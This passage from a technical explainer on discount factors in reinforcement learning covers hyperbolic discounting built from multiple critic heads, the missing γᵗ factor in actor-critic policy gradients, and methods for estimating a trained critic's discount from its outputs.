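∫₀^∞ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) ∫₀^∞ e^(−λ(1/k + t)) dλ = (1/k)/(1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

This is hyperbolic discounting. With k = 0.05, a reward 20 steps away has a weight of 0.5 and one 200 steps away has a weight of 0.09. If the agent knew the hazard was exactly 0.05, the weights would be 0.37 and 0.00005. Other beliefs about the hazard lead to other curves. For instance, if every hazard between 0 and k is equally likely, the weight is (1 − e^(−kt))/(kt).

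Hyperbolic weights have an infinite sum, so Fedus and colleagues consider only tasks that end. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) uses a wider family of beliefs that gives weights of 1/(1 + t/β)^α. Sozou's case has α = 1 and β = 1/k. If α is above 1, the value is finite as long as the rewards are bounded, but if α is 1 or less, an agent that earns 1 point at every step forever has an infinite value.

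Hyperbolic weights also produce preference reversals, which exponential weights can't. Fedus and colleagues describe a stranger who offers someone $1 million now or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the million. If the stranger offers the same amounts in 365 and 366 days, many would wait the extra day. With k = 0.2 per day, tomorrow's $1.1 million is worth about $917,000 now, so taking the million is better. When both payments are delayed by a year, they are worth $13,514 and $14,825, so waiting is better. The preference switches when the smaller payment is five days away.

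Fedus and colleagues cite experiments in which humans, monkeys, rats and pigeons discount in roughly this way, though they note that researchers have debated the model's accuracy. Economists have shown that uncertainty about when a reward will arrive can also cause reversals, so unknown risk isn't the only possible explanation.

### Building hyperbolic values from ordinary critics

The TD target multiplies the next state's value by the same γ at every step, so it can't produce hyperbolic weights directly. Fedus and colleagues get around this by writing the hyperbolic weight as an average of exponential ones:

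∫₀¹ x^(kt) dx = 1/(1 + kt)

For each x, x^(kt) is an ordinary discount weight with γ = xᵏ, and the hyperbolic weight is the average of these weights over x. Since a value is a sum of weighted rewards, the hyperbolic Q-value is the average over x of the Q-values with discount xᵏ.

The exact average would need infinitely many critics, so the practical version uses a finite set of discounts. Its network has shared lower layers and one small output, or head, for each discount. Each head learns from its own TD target, r + γᵢ max Qᵢ(s′,a′). To get the hyperbolic value, the agent multiplies each head's output by the width of the interval of x that the head covers, then adds the results.

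With k = 0.05 and ten heads at x = 0, 0.1, …, 0.9, the combined weight is 0.45 instead of 0.5 at 20 steps. At 200 steps it is 0.049 instead of 0.091, because the largest discount among the heads is only 0.995. Fedus and colleagues therefore place more heads close to x = 1. They also set a maximum discount, because training can become unstable near γ = 1.

The averaging is exact only if all the heads evaluate the same policy. If each head's target uses that head's own highest-valued action, the heads may predict rewards for different policies, and their average may not be the value of any one policy.

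### Pathworld

Fedus and colleagues first tested the method in Pathworld, where the agent makes one decision, which path to follow. Path i takes i² steps and pays i points at the end. The environment draws a new hazard for each episode from an exponential distribution with mean 0.05, and the agent doesn't observe it. The correct value of path i is therefore i/(1 + 0.05i²). The table compares some of these values with those at two fixed discounts:

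| Path | Steps | Reward | Correct value | Value at γ = 0.975 | Value at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.81 | 1.92 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 2.22 | 2.67 | 3.41 |
| 8 | 64 | 8 | 1.90 | 1.58 | 4.20 |

An agent with γ = 0.975 picks path 4, which ties with path 5 for the highest value. But if only paths 2 and 8 were open, it would choose the wrong one.

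The combined heads had a mean squared error of 0.002 across the paths, while the single discounts tested had errors between 0.566 and 2.809. This result depends on using the correct k. With k set to 0.1 instead of 0.05, the error was 0.493, still below that of the best single discount. Setting k to 0.025 or 0.2 gave errors of 0.814 and 1.281, both worse than the best single discount. When the hazard came from a uniform distribution with the same mean, the hyperbolic agent's error was 0.235, barely better than the 0.266 for γ = 0.975. The approximation works in Pathworld, but a well-chosen γ can do nearly as well when the assumed risk is somewhat wrong.

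### Atari and the benefit of extra predictions

For Atari, Fedus and colleagues added the heads to a version of Rainbow, an agent that combines DQN with several later improvements. The new agent chose its actions using the hyperbolic values and outscored Rainbow on 14 of 19 games, with three runs per game.

This agent differed from Rainbow both in learning values for many discounts and in acting on their combination. To separate the two effects, the researchers trained another agent that had the same heads but acted only on the one with the largest γ. Its scores were not significantly different from the hyperbolic agent's, so the improvement seems to come from learning values for many discounts. The extra heads serve as an auxiliary task, making additional predictions that help the shared layers learn useful features.

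In the published scores for 60 games, the agent that acted on one head beat Rainbow on 39, tied on 3 and did worse on 18. It scored 64,985 in Seaquest, compared with Rainbow's 11,792, but only 889 in Private Eye, compared with Rainbow's 21,591.

The benefit also depends on the rest of the agent. Adding the heads to C51 improved performance in 9 of 10 games. In Rainbow, they worked poorly with prioritised replay, which trains more often on experiences with large TD errors. The first version set priorities by averaging the errors of all the heads, but using only the error of the head with the largest γ looked better in preliminary runs.

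The Atari comparison is a weak test of hyperbolic discounting itself, because the "hyperbolic" agent may have been more short-sighted than the agent with a single exponential discount. The settings listed for the agents that acted on one head give a maximum discount of 0.99 and k = 0.01. Leaving out every discount above 0.99 changes the combined weight from 1/(1 + 0.01t) to 0.99ᵗ/(1 + 0.01t), after rescaling so that an immediate reward has a weight of 1. If the hyperbolic agent used the same settings, it gave a reward 100 steps away a weight of about 0.18, compared with 0.5 under true hyperbolic discounting and 0.37 under γ = 0.99 alone.

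### Other designs with several discounts

Researchers trained predictors with different discounts well before this work. Horde, which Richard Sutton and colleagues introduced in 2011, runs many general value functions in parallel on the same stream of experience. For example, a robot could predict the discounted sum of a light sensor's future readings at both γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99. Each predictor has its own TD target. The designer has to choose the discounts in advance and add a predictor for each.

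*Gamma-Nets* (2019) replaces the separate predictors with one network that receives γ as an input along with the state. For a given γ, the target is r + γV(s′, γ), so a single experience can train the network at many discounts. The network can then estimate values at discounts between those used in training, provided it generalises correctly. That can be hard near γ = 1, where raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 can make the correct output ten times as large. The paper tests the network on predicting a square wave, a robot arm's sensor signals and rewards in Atari games.

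TD(Δ), from *Separating value functions across time-scales* (2019), uses several discounts to learn the value at the largest one. It starts with an increasing list of discounts, γ₀ to γ_Z. The first output, W₀, is the ordinary value at γ₀. Each later output is the difference between two neighbouring values:

W_z(s) = V_z(s) − V_(z−1)(s)

where V_z is the value at γ_z. Adding all the outputs gives the value at γ_Z. Subtracting one TD target from the next gives the target for each difference:

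W_z(s) ← (γ_z − γ_(z−1)) V_(z−1)(s′) + γ_z W_z(s′)

The actual reward cancels out. In its place is the value at the next smaller discount, multiplied by the gap between the two discounts. Each output therefore has an ordinary TD problem of its own, and all of them can learn at the same time. With discounts of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, the outputs are:

| Output | 1 point at every step | A single point in 100 steps |
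|---|---|---|
| W₀ | 10 | 0.00003 |
| W₁ | 90 | 0.37 |
| W₂ | 900 | 0.54 |
| Sum, the value at γ = 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.90 |

The short-range part can settle quickly while the longer-range parts are still being learned. The recommended targets for the original method include several observed rewards. *Composite Q-learning* (2019), which extends TD(Δ) to Q-learning, points out that such targets are hard to use when the data come from a different policy, and uses one-step targets instead.

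Some agents use different discounts for different rewards. Fedus and colleagues mention a 2018 agent for games that are hard to explore, which had one discount for the game's rewards and another for the bonus it gave itself for exploring. DeepMind's Agent57, published in 2020, learns a family of policies, each with its own discount and weight on the exploration bonus. A separate algorithm picks one policy for each episode, favouring those that have scored well recently, so Agent57 chooses between horizons instead of averaging them.

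### Weights that depend on the state

Samiei and colleagues train a separate table of Q-values for each discount, along with a small network that learns how to combine them. The network takes the current state and outputs a weight for each table, with the weights adding up to 1. The agent acts on the weighted sum. The network learns from an undiscounted TD target, so the aim is to predict total reward.

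They tested this on three grid tasks in a row, with 4,000 episodes each. The best single horizon differed between tasks. It was 16 to 32 steps for collecting 40 scattered rewards, and anything from 32 to 512 steps for reaching a goal among lava cells. It was 128 steps for the third task, which had a 36-point jackpot with a time limit and eight rewards of half a point.

The agent earned between 36 and 40 of the 40 available points throughout, but the results varied by seed. In the third task every seed learned to reach the jackpot, while collecting the small rewards was less reliable. Four seeds gave the most weight to one of the three best discounts and five favoured worse ones. (The researchers ran ten seeds but describe the weights for only nine.)

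The researchers also helped the agent adapt at each change of task by resetting its exploration and its learning rate, which they had tuned for the new task. They did not compare their method with other ways of adapting the discount, leaving that for future work.

The undiscounted target fits the regulariser view. If one of the tables has γ = 1 and exact values, that table alone satisfies the target. Shorter horizons are therefore useful to the network only when the long-range values contain errors.

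### Why the agent needs a clock

The weights in Samiei and colleagues' method change with the state, but hyperbolic discounting requires weights that change with elapsed time. Suppose an agent believes its world is equally likely to have a 10% or a 1% chance of ending after each step. It has one head with γ = 0.9 and one with γ = 0.99, and gives each a weight of one half. It can take 10 points now or 15 points ten steps later. At the start of an episode, the later reward is worth 9.4 points, so the agent should take the 10.

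If the same choice comes up after 50 steps, the agent should wait. A world with a 10% risk has a 0.5% chance of lasting that long, and a world with a 1% risk has a 61% chance. The agent is therefore almost certainly in the safer world, so the weights on the two heads should now be 0.8% and 99.2%. This makes the later reward worth 13.5 points.

Fedus and colleagues' method uses the same weights at every step, so it takes the 10 points both times. This contradicts the agent's plan at the start of the episode, which was to wait, because 10 points at step 50 were then worth 3.05 and 15 points at step 60 were worth 4.12. Pathworld could not reveal this problem because its only decision comes at step 0.

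Schultheis and colleagues made this criticism in 2022. In their continuous-time method, the value depends on both the state and the elapsed time. Under Sozou's belief, the expected hazard after surviving for time t is k/(1 + kt). With k = 0.05, the expected hazard falls from 0.05 at the start to 0.025 after 20 steps and 0.0045 after 200.

Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, apply the same idea to agents with several heads. If head i starts with weight wᵢ, its weight after t steps is

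wᵢγᵢᵗ / (w₁γ₁ᵗ + w₂γ₂ᵗ + …)

This is the calculation in the example above. The network also receives the elapsed time as an input, because the best action in a state can depend on it.

If the agent tracks how much time has passed, hyperbolic discounting no longer makes it abandon its plans. By day 365, someone who chose the $1.1 million in 366 days has seen the stranger's promise hold for a year. The risk now looks small, so waiting one more day still makes sense. Taking the million instead would mean judging the risk as if the stranger had just made the promise.

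Moghimi and colleagues illustrate preference reversals with an investor who can pay for one goal halfway through and another, worth twice as much, at the end. Over 30 periods, the agent bought the early goal in 44% of runs with hyperbolic discounting and 28% with γ = 0.99. But rewards arrive on only two dates, so only the ratio of the two weights matters, and a fixed γ of about 0.977 gives the same ratio as the hyperbolic discount. The result therefore doesn't show that the task needs hyperbolic discounting. A ten-period version would need a γ of about 0.964, so a single γ is insufficient only if it must be used for both versions.

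They also trained agents on 50 Atari games, with three runs per game. The table compares the agent whose weights change over time with four others:

| Comparison agent | Games where changing weights did better | Median improvement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed hyperbolic weights, no clock | 39 | 18.1 |
| Fixed hyperbolic weights, with a clock | 33 | 8.0 |
| Ten heads, acts on the largest discount, no clock | 36 | 17.0 |
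| One head with γ = 0.99, no clock | 40 | 51.3 |

The second row is the fairest comparison because both agents receive the same inputs. The median improvement falls by more than half when the agent with fixed weights also receives the time as an input.

Some of the remaining gain may come from the approximation. Under the researchers' spacing rule, the first of the ten heads has γ = 0 and about a third of the starting weight. The agent with fixed weights therefore gives extra weight to immediate reward throughout the game, while the other agent gives this head no weight after the first step.

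The scores are totals of clipped rewards, so they don't measure how well the agents pursue a hyperbolic objective. As an episode continues, the weights shift towards the heads with the longest horizons, making the agent more far-sighted. This could raise an undiscounted total even if hyperbolic discounting had no advantage of its own.

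## Which objective a discounted critic trains the policy to pursue

If the discount defines the task, an agent that learns from a critic with γ = 0.99 should maximise the return at γ = 0.99. This follows directly for DQN, which chooses actions using the critic's own values. PPO and other actor-critic methods instead use the critic to train a separate policy, the actor. Standard code for these methods omits a factor that the discounted objective requires, so it is less clear what the policy learns to maximise.

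After each action, the training algorithm compares the TD target with the critic's estimate for the current state. If the target is higher, the action turned out better than expected, and the algorithm makes it more likely in that state; if lower, less likely.

### The missing factor

Let J be the expected discounted return from the start of a run. The policy gradient is the direction in which a small change to the policy's weights raises J fastest:

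∇J = E[Σ γᵗ Q(sₜ,aₜ) ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)]

Here π(aₜ|sₜ) is the probability of the action taken at step t, and ∇log π is the change in the weights that makes this action more likely. Q discounts later rewards back to step t, and the factor γᵗ discounts them from there to the start of the run. At γ = 0.99, an improvement worth 10 points at step 500 adds only 0.066 to J.

Standard code omits the factor γᵗ that should weight the state at step t, so every state has a weight of 1. With γ = 0.99, a state at step 500 should have a weight of 0.0066. Omitting the factor has a practical benefit. In a run of 1,000 steps, the correct weights would put half of the total on the first 69 steps and only 5% on everything after step 300, so most of the data would hardly affect the policy.

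Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, reviewed all eight policy gradient algorithms in a popular code library, including PPO. None of them weighted the policy's updates by γᵗ, and only one of the eight papers that introduced them pointed this out. Two of the papers made false claims about the gradient, such as the A3C paper's description of its update as an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected discounted return. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) also notes that researchers have often mistaken the update without γᵗ for the true gradient.

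### An average-reward interpretation

In *Bias in Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Thomas (2014) found that several natural-gradient algorithms also omit γᵗ. The natural gradient measures a step by how much it changes the policy's behaviour rather than its weights. Without γᵗ, these algorithms give late states as much influence as early ones. Thomas argued that this makes them better suited to maximising average reward, which also weights states by how often the agent visits them.

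Thomas proved that the two match exactly in certain environments. The match requires that the share of time spent in each state not depend on the policy, which *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Zhang, Laroche and colleagues, 2022) describes as a strong condition. A robot learning to walk breaks this condition because it spends less time on the floor as it improves.

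Thomas also derived versions that include γᵗ, but considered them impractical and recommended them only when maximising the discounted return is essential. Another solution is to end each training run with probability 1 − γ after every step and use no discount. Thomas objects that this can waste a lot of data. At γ = 0.99, it would keep about 100 steps of a 1,000-step run on average.

### An update that follows no objective

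Nota and Thomas show that an algorithm without γᵗ does not, in general, maximise any other objective either. They rewrite the common update as a weighted sum of the gradients of the states' values. The starting state has a weight of 1, and each later visit to a state adds 1 − γ to that state's weight. At γ = 0.99, the later visits in a 1,000-step run add up to about 10, or ten times the starting state's weight. The update treats these weights as fixed, although changing the policy changes which states the agent visits, and therefore the weights.

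The counterexample has two states. From the first state, the agent moves to the second with probability p, and otherwise the run ends. In the second state, it earns 1 point with probability q. The discounted return is γpq, and the policy has a separate weight for each probability. In the common update, a small rise in p is worth γq per unit, because the point is still one step away. A small rise in q is worth p per unit, because the point is immediate. Including γᵗ would make the rise in q worth γp per unit.

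If an update follows the slope of some objective, adding up the slope along a path gives the change in that objective. A path that returns to its starting point must therefore give zero. Take γ = 0.9 and start with p and q both at 0.2:

- Raising p to 0.8 gives 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.108.
- Raising q to 0.8 gives 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.
- Lowering p back to 0.2 gives −0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = −0.432.
- Lowering q back to 0.2 gives −0.2 × 0.6 = −0.12.

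The total is 0.036, so no objective has these slopes. Nota and Thomas prove this with second derivatives. A smooth objective has the same second derivatives whichever order they are taken in, but here one order gives γ times the result of the other.

The update can also lead to the worst possible policy. In another of the paper's examples, γ is 0 and one weight controls the choice between actions A and B in every state. In the first state, A gives 1 point and B gives −1. In the second, A gives −2 points followed by 100, and B gives 2 points followed by −100. Because γ is 0, only the immediate rewards count, so A is better by 2 points in the first state and worse by 4 in the second. The common update omits γᵗ and counts both states equally, so it moves the policy towards always choosing B. The discounted return then approaches −1, compared with 1 for always choosing A, and the total reward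 approaches −99, compared with 99. If the update included γᵗ, only the first state would count and the agent would learn to choose A.

Nota and Thomas chose γ = 0 for simplicity and say that similar examples exist for γ of 0.99 or higher if the task is long enough. An October 2026 revision of their paper limits the proof to updates that use exact values and sum over whole runs of the current policy. The proof doesn't cover complete algorithms such as PPO, which builds a temporary objective from each batch of data and follows that objective's gradient. Nor does it show that the common update usually works badly, and Nota and Thomas acknowledge that methods without γᵗ have been effective in practice.

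### When the goal is undiscounted

To explain this success, Zhang and colleagues distinguish the three discounts used in the objective, the policy's update and the critic. If the objective is the total reward, all three should be 1. Leaving γᵗ out of the policy's update is then correct, and the error comes from using a critic with γ below 1.

In experiments on simulated MuJoCo robots, PPO was trained with critic discounts of 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.995 and 1, using 30 training runs per setting and a limit of 1,000 steps per episode. The best discount was always below 1, and γ = 1 usually lowered the score, even though the score was undiscounted.

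One explanation is variance, since default PPO trains its critic mostly on observed returns, which vary a lot when rewards hundreds of steps away count in full. Zhang and colleagues therefore switched the critic to one-step TD targets, which contain only one random reward and one random next state. This improved PPO at γ = 1 in four tasks, but discounts below 1 still did better.

In a further experiment, the critic was given extra data. At each step, the simulator was reset to the same state, more actions were tried, and the resulting targets were averaged. Averaging should reduce noise. The extra data caused little harm at γ = 0.99, but at γ = 1 it significantly lowered performance in four of six tasks. The extra targets rely on the critic's estimates for states it hasn't trained on, so the result suggests that the critic generalises less well at γ = 1.

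A third experiment replaced the discount with a fixed horizon, so the critic predicted the undiscounted reward over the next H steps. This method also needs a separate output for every shorter horizon. When the network had outputs only up to H, an intermediate H usually worked best. When it had all 1,024 outputs regardless of H and the policy used output H, the longest horizon was almost always among the best. A shorter horizon therefore helped only when it also reduced what the network's shared layers had to learn. This is the strongest evidence that ease of representation matters, because lower variance alone should have helped in both designs.

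A small simulation by Zhang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They gave each of 100 states 30 random features, made some states indistinguishable, and calculated the best possible linear fit to the true values. The relative error grew with γ, even though the calculation involved no sampling noise. They don't claim that a higher discount factor always makes values harder to represent.

### When the goal is discounted

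If the objective is the discounted return, the critic's discount is correct and the error is the missing γᵗ factor in the policy update. Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary PPO with DisPPO, a version that includes this factor, on 12 combinations of robot and discount. Ordinary PPO did better on 8 of them, even when they scored both by discounted return.

To explain this, they split the weight of 1 that PPO gives every step into two parts:

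1 = γᵗ + (1 − γᵗ)

The first part, γᵗ, is the correct weight. They suggest that the second, 1 − γᵗ, works as an auxiliary task that helps the policy's network learn useful features from later steps. Their test, AuxPPO, gives the network two policy outputs. One chooses the agent's actions and is trained with weight γᵗ. The other is trained with weight 1 − γᵗ and never acts, so it can help only through the layers the two outputs share.

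AuxPPO roughly matched ordinary PPO by the end of training in five of the eight tasks where PPO had beaten DisPPO. Zhang and colleagues report that AuxPPO improved on DisPPO in all eight, but call the improvement unclear on the Ant robot at discounts of 0.9, 0.93 and 0.95. They suspect the small γᵗ weights made the acting output learn slowly.

They also built versions of the tasks in which rewards change sign once γᵗ falls below 0.05. At γ = 0.95 this happens after 59 steps, so about 94% of a full 1,000-step run rewards the opposite behaviour but barely affects the discounted return. Ordinary PPO did much worse than both DisPPO and AuxPPO in 10 of these 12 tasks. Dropping γᵗ therefore helps when later steps resemble earlier ones but can seriously hurt performance when they don't. The reversed rewards are an extreme case chosen to expose this weakness.

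### How the mismatch shrinks near γ = 1

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*, measure how far the common update is from the correct one. They compare the share of weight each state has with and without γᵗ, and add up the differences over all the states. The sum can't exceed 2. For tasks that end, they prove that it is at most

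2m(1−γ)/(1−α)

where α is the largest possible chance that a run is still going after m steps. They prove a similar limit for continuing tasks. In both cases, the difference between the two normalised update directions is also at most a constant times 1 − γ.

The constants can be large. For a task that always lasts 1,000 steps, m must be at least 1,000. If the agent never visits the same state twice, the limit and the actual difference are:

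| Discount | Limit from the formula | Actual difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 20 | 1.34 |
| 0.999 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 0.9999 | 0.2 | 0.025 |

At γ = 0.99, the most common discount for MuJoCo robots, the upper limit on the difference is uninformative because it is at least 2, and no difference can exceed 2 anyway. The actual mismatch is still large at this discount. Whether a discount counts as close to 1 has to be judged relative to the length of the run.

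Wang and colleagues also prove that the common update, which drops γᵗ, reaches the best discounted policy if the policy has separate parameters for each state and any state can be the starting one. Dropping γᵗ then changes how fast the policy improves in each state, but not which action it ends up favoring. This is consistent with Nota and Thomas's worst-case example, where a single parameter controlled the policy in every state and different states' updates changed it in opposite directions. With separate parameters, the common update can even be faster. Suppose that, under the best policy, two states get 80% and 20% of the weight without γᵗ, and 90% and 10% with it. With the same step size, the remaining error under the common update is eventually about 19% smaller than under the correct one.

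For neural networks, the guarantee is weaker. If the objective is smooth enough, training repeatedly comes close to points where the size of the correct gradient is at most proportional to 1 − γ, but a small gradient doesn't ensure a good policy. In tests on two small grid worlds and a swinging robot arm, the two updates generally gave more similar results as γ approached 1. At lower values of γ, the common update often learned faster, although the corrected one learned faster at first in some settings.

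### One algorithm for two goals

These results weaken but don't refute the view that γ defines the task, because the critic's discount still determines which action looks better in each state. The drone trained at γ = 0.8 would choose the four coins over the 5-point chest with or without γᵗ, since it makes that choice at step 0, where γᵗ is 1. Omitting γᵗ changes how training trades off one state against another when the same weights affect the policy in many states, as in any neural network. The agent can then be short-sighted in every state without maximising its discounted return from the start.

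The regulariser view gains more support. In Zhang and colleagues' undiscounted tests, a critic with γ below 1 gave better total scores, as that view predicts. They also suggest a reason for discounting besides scarce data, which is that long-horizon values seem harder for a network to represent. This evidence comes from one algorithm on one family of simulated robots, so the best discount may differ elsewhere.

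A critic's horizon is therefore weak evidence of the horizon the designer used to judge the policy. One designer may want the highest total reward and use γ = 0.99 in the critic to make training easier. Another may want the highest discounted return at γ = 0.99 and drop the γᵗ factor because ordinary PPO learns better without it. Both would run the same code and, with the same random seed, get identical critics and policies. They would differ only in whether they scored the policy by total or discounted reward.

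## Whether the discount can be recovered from a trained critic

Anyone reading a critic's output needs to know its discount factor, γ. If the training configuration is missing, an interpreter who has the trained network, can run the agent in its environment, and knows the rewards can often estimate γ from the critic's outputs.

### Tests that use known rewards

When the next state is certain, a correct critic satisfies V(s) = r + γV(s′), or

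V(s) − r = γV(s′)

The interpreter can record many transitions, plot V(s) − r against V(s′) and fit a straight line, whose slope is γ. Naik and colleagues describe a three-state loop that pays 3 points for the move from A to B and nothing for the other moves. At γ = 0.9, they give values of 11.07, 8.97 and 9.96 for A, B and C. Dividing V(s) − r by V(s′) for each move gives (11.07 − 3)/8.97, 8.97/9.96 and 9.96/11.07, which all round to 0.90.

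A constant offset in the outputs moves the line up or down but doesn't change its slope. With reward centering, the loop's values become 1.07, −1.03 and −0.04. Dividing B's value by C's now gives about 26, which can't be a discount, but the line through the three points still has a slope of 0.90. The interpreter can also recover γ when the scale is unknown, by regressing the output on the reward and the next output. The coefficient on the next output is γ. This works for PopArt's normalised outputs even without the saved μ and σ, provided that the rewards vary.

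On a stretch without reward, V(s) = γV(s′), so the output grows by a factor of 1/γ per step. If it rises from 0.605 to 1.0 over 50 steps, then

γ = (0.605/1.0)^(1/50) = 0.99

This growth test doesn't require knowing the size of the later rewards, and it still works if the critic's values are all multiplied by a constant, but adding a constant to them invalidates it. It also needs readings taken many steps apart. If the first reading is 5% too high, an estimate over 50 steps gives an effective horizon of 111 steps instead of 100. Over 5 steps, the same error gives about 3,400.

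In a continuing task, the interpreter can also divide the critic's average output by the average reward to get the effective horizon, provided the outputs are in reward units with no offset.

### Random outcomes and imperfect critics

If the next state is random, V(s′) in the equation becomes an average over the possible next states. Suppose a state gives no reward and leads with equal probability to states with values 0 and 100. At γ = 0.99, its value is 49.5. Dividing 49.5 by the average of 50 recovers γ, but plotting it against the individual outcomes, 0 and 100, gives a flat line with a slope of 0 instead of 0.99. To estimate the average, the interpreter can reset the environment to the same state and repeat the step, or average over many similar transitions.

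Errors in the critic also distort the slope. If they are independent from state to state and a tenth as large as the spread of the true values, they lower the slope from 0.99 to 0.98, which halves the apparent horizon. Neighbouring states often share most of their error because the network receives similar inputs, and shared errors distort the slope much less. The values also have to differ enough between states, because if they are all the same, the plot is a single point and has no slope.

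Dividing the average of V(s) − r by the average of V(s′) can recover γ even if many individual values are wrong. If a network has an adjustable constant in its output layer and learns from one-step TD targets, training settles only when the average TD error is zero, so the first average equals γ times the second. This holds for the data the critic trained on, and only if training has converged.

A state-value critic estimates returns under one policy, so the transitions used to recover the discount have to come from that policy. For a critic trained by Q-learning, the transitions can include any action, because the interpreter compares Q(s,a) − r with the highest Q-value in the next state.

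An interpreter without access to the environment might use a learned model of it to predict the next states. *Self-Consistent Models and Values* (2021) points out that the true model and true values agree by definition, but a model and a critic that learn separately may agree only in the limit of training. A poor slope could then come from either the model or the critic.

### Endings that look like discounting

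If an environment has a 1% chance of ending after each step and the interpreter records only the steps where the run continues, a critic with γ = 0.99 appears to have a discount of 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98. The apparent horizon is 50 steps instead of 100. Counting each ending as a next state with value 0 corrects the estimate.

The apparent discount can't be corrected for the risk of an episode ending if that risk existed only in training. An apparent discount of 0.98 may come from γ = 0.98 and no risk, or from γ = 0.99 and a risk per step of (0.99 − 0.98)/0.99, or 1.01%, by the formula in *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021). A risk that varies between states is easier to detect because the apparent discount is lower in the more dangerous states, whereas a fixed γ is the same everywhere.

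Time limits cause a similar problem. Designers often stop a run after a fixed number of steps and reset the environment, even when the task has no end. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways to train on the last step. The code can treat the timeout as a true ending, with a target of r, or it can keep the usual target of r + γV(s′).

They illustrate the difference in a grid world with goals worth 50 and 20 points. Each move costs 1 point, γ is 0.99 and each run lasts at most three steps. The agent doesn't know how many steps remain. For squares that aren't next to a goal, a third of the updates happen at the time limit and leave out the next state's value. The learned values therefore satisfy

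V(s) = −1 + (2/3) × 0.99 × V(s′)

where s′ is the best neighbouring square. A square next to the larger goal has a value of 49, and the square before it has a value of 31.3. The slope test gives (31.3 + 1)/49, or 0.66, although every target that included a next state used 0.99.

With a limit of 1,000 steps, the effect on the same critic would be much smaller. If the agent were equally likely to be in a given state at every step of the run, the apparent discount would be about 0.989. But the chance of reaching the limit in a given state depends on the policy. Pardo and colleagues note that an agent that stays in its starting state reaches the limit there once every T steps, while one that always leaves never reaches it there.

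On a simulated pendulum task with a 1,000-step limit, an agent that was not given the remaining time learned roughly the same value throughout the run, so the slope test has almost no slope to measure. An agent that received the remaining time as an input learned values that fell correctly as the limit approached. The slope test works on that critic if the interpreter supplies the correct remaining time for each state.

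Keeping the usual target at timeouts also removes the distortion, and it can greatly affect behaviour. Pardo and colleagues trained a one-legged robot this way on runs of only 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps. The training code shows which target the designer used, but anyone with that code can probably find γ in it too.

### Other distortions

The table shows some readings for critics whose true discount is 0.99:

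| Situation | Apparent discount | Apparent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| No complications | 0.99 | 100 steps |
| 1% chance of ending per step, endings left out | 0.98 | 50 steps |
| Three-step limit treated as an ending | 0.66 | 3 steps |
| 1,000-step limit treated as an ending | 0.989 | 91 steps |
| Agent acts every fourth frame, interpreter counts frames | 0.9975 | 400 frames |
| Symlog outputs near a value of 100, growth test | 0.998 | 464 steps |

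A horizon of 400 frames is the same as one of 100 decisions, so the frame-based reading is an error only if the interpreter reports the horizon as 400 decisions.

If a critic's outputs are transformed, the growth curve bends, which can reveal the transform. Under symlog, a true discount of 0.99 appears as 0.993 near a value of 1 and 0.998 near a value of 100. The interpreter can undo the transform and repeat the test, though random outcomes may still leave an error. If rewards were clipped during training, the interpreter has to subtract the clipped reward, because the critic was not trained on the original one.

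Some critics don't have a single γ to recover. With the hyperbolic weight 1/(1 + 0.05t), the growth test gives a γ of about 0.975 when the reward is 20 steps away and 0.995 when it is 200 steps away. *AdaGamma* (2026) trains a second network to choose a discount for each state, so that a one-step estimate matches a longer return calculated with a reference discount. A line fitted to all the states of a critic trained this way would give a blend of their discounts.

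### Unknown rewards

Without the rewards, the method fails. For any discount γ′, the reward

r′ = V(s) − γ′V(s′)

explains the critic perfectly. At γ = 0.99, the loop's values are about 101, 99 and 100. The true rewards are 3, 0 and 0, but rewards of 11.9, 9 and 9.1 with a discount of 0.9 lead to the same values. So do rewards of 101, 99 and 100 with a discount of 0.

If the next state is random, its average value takes the place of V(s′), and the same holds for action values. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses the fact that, for a given policy, environment and discount below 1, each bounded reward function has exactly one matching set of action values. A set of action values therefore implies exactly one reward function for each discount, so a more accurate critic doesn't narrow down which discount was used.

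Partial knowledge of the rewards can be enough. An interpreter who knows that most moves in the loop pay nothing can reject 0.9, because it implies a reward of at least 9 on every move. Knowing that two states pay the same amount is also enough, whatever the amount is. Setting their implied rewards equal gives

γ = (V(s₁) − V(s₂))/(V(s₁′) − V(s₂′))

The moves from B and C earn the same reward. With the loop's values at γ = 0.9, the formula gives (8.967 − 9.963)/(9.963 − 11.070), or 0.90. The two next states must have different values, or the formula divides by zero.

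### Discounts from people's choices

Economists face a harder version of this problem because they see people's choices and circumstances, but not the payoffs or values. In a dynamic discrete choice model, a person or firm repeatedly picks one of several options to maximise discounted payoffs. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) builds on a 2002 result by Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar. Without further restrictions, the same choices can be explained by some set of payoffs at any discount from 0 up to, but not including, 1. Researchers therefore usually pick a plausible discount, such as 0.95, before estimating anything else.

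Magnac and Thesmar also showed that the discount can be identified from two states that have different prospects for the future but are equal in one particular comparison between sequences of choices. Abbring and Daljord object that this comparison mixes current and future payoffs, so assuming it is equal in both states is hard to justify in practice. They assume instead that two current payoffs are equal.

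Drug insurance is one example. Patients pay 25% of the cost of their prescriptions until their total spending for the year reaches $2,510, then pay the full cost up to a higher limit. If a given purchase has the same immediate payoff at two spending levels below $2,510, but patients buy less at the level closer to the threshold, the reason must be the higher price ahead. The size of the change then gives information about their discount.

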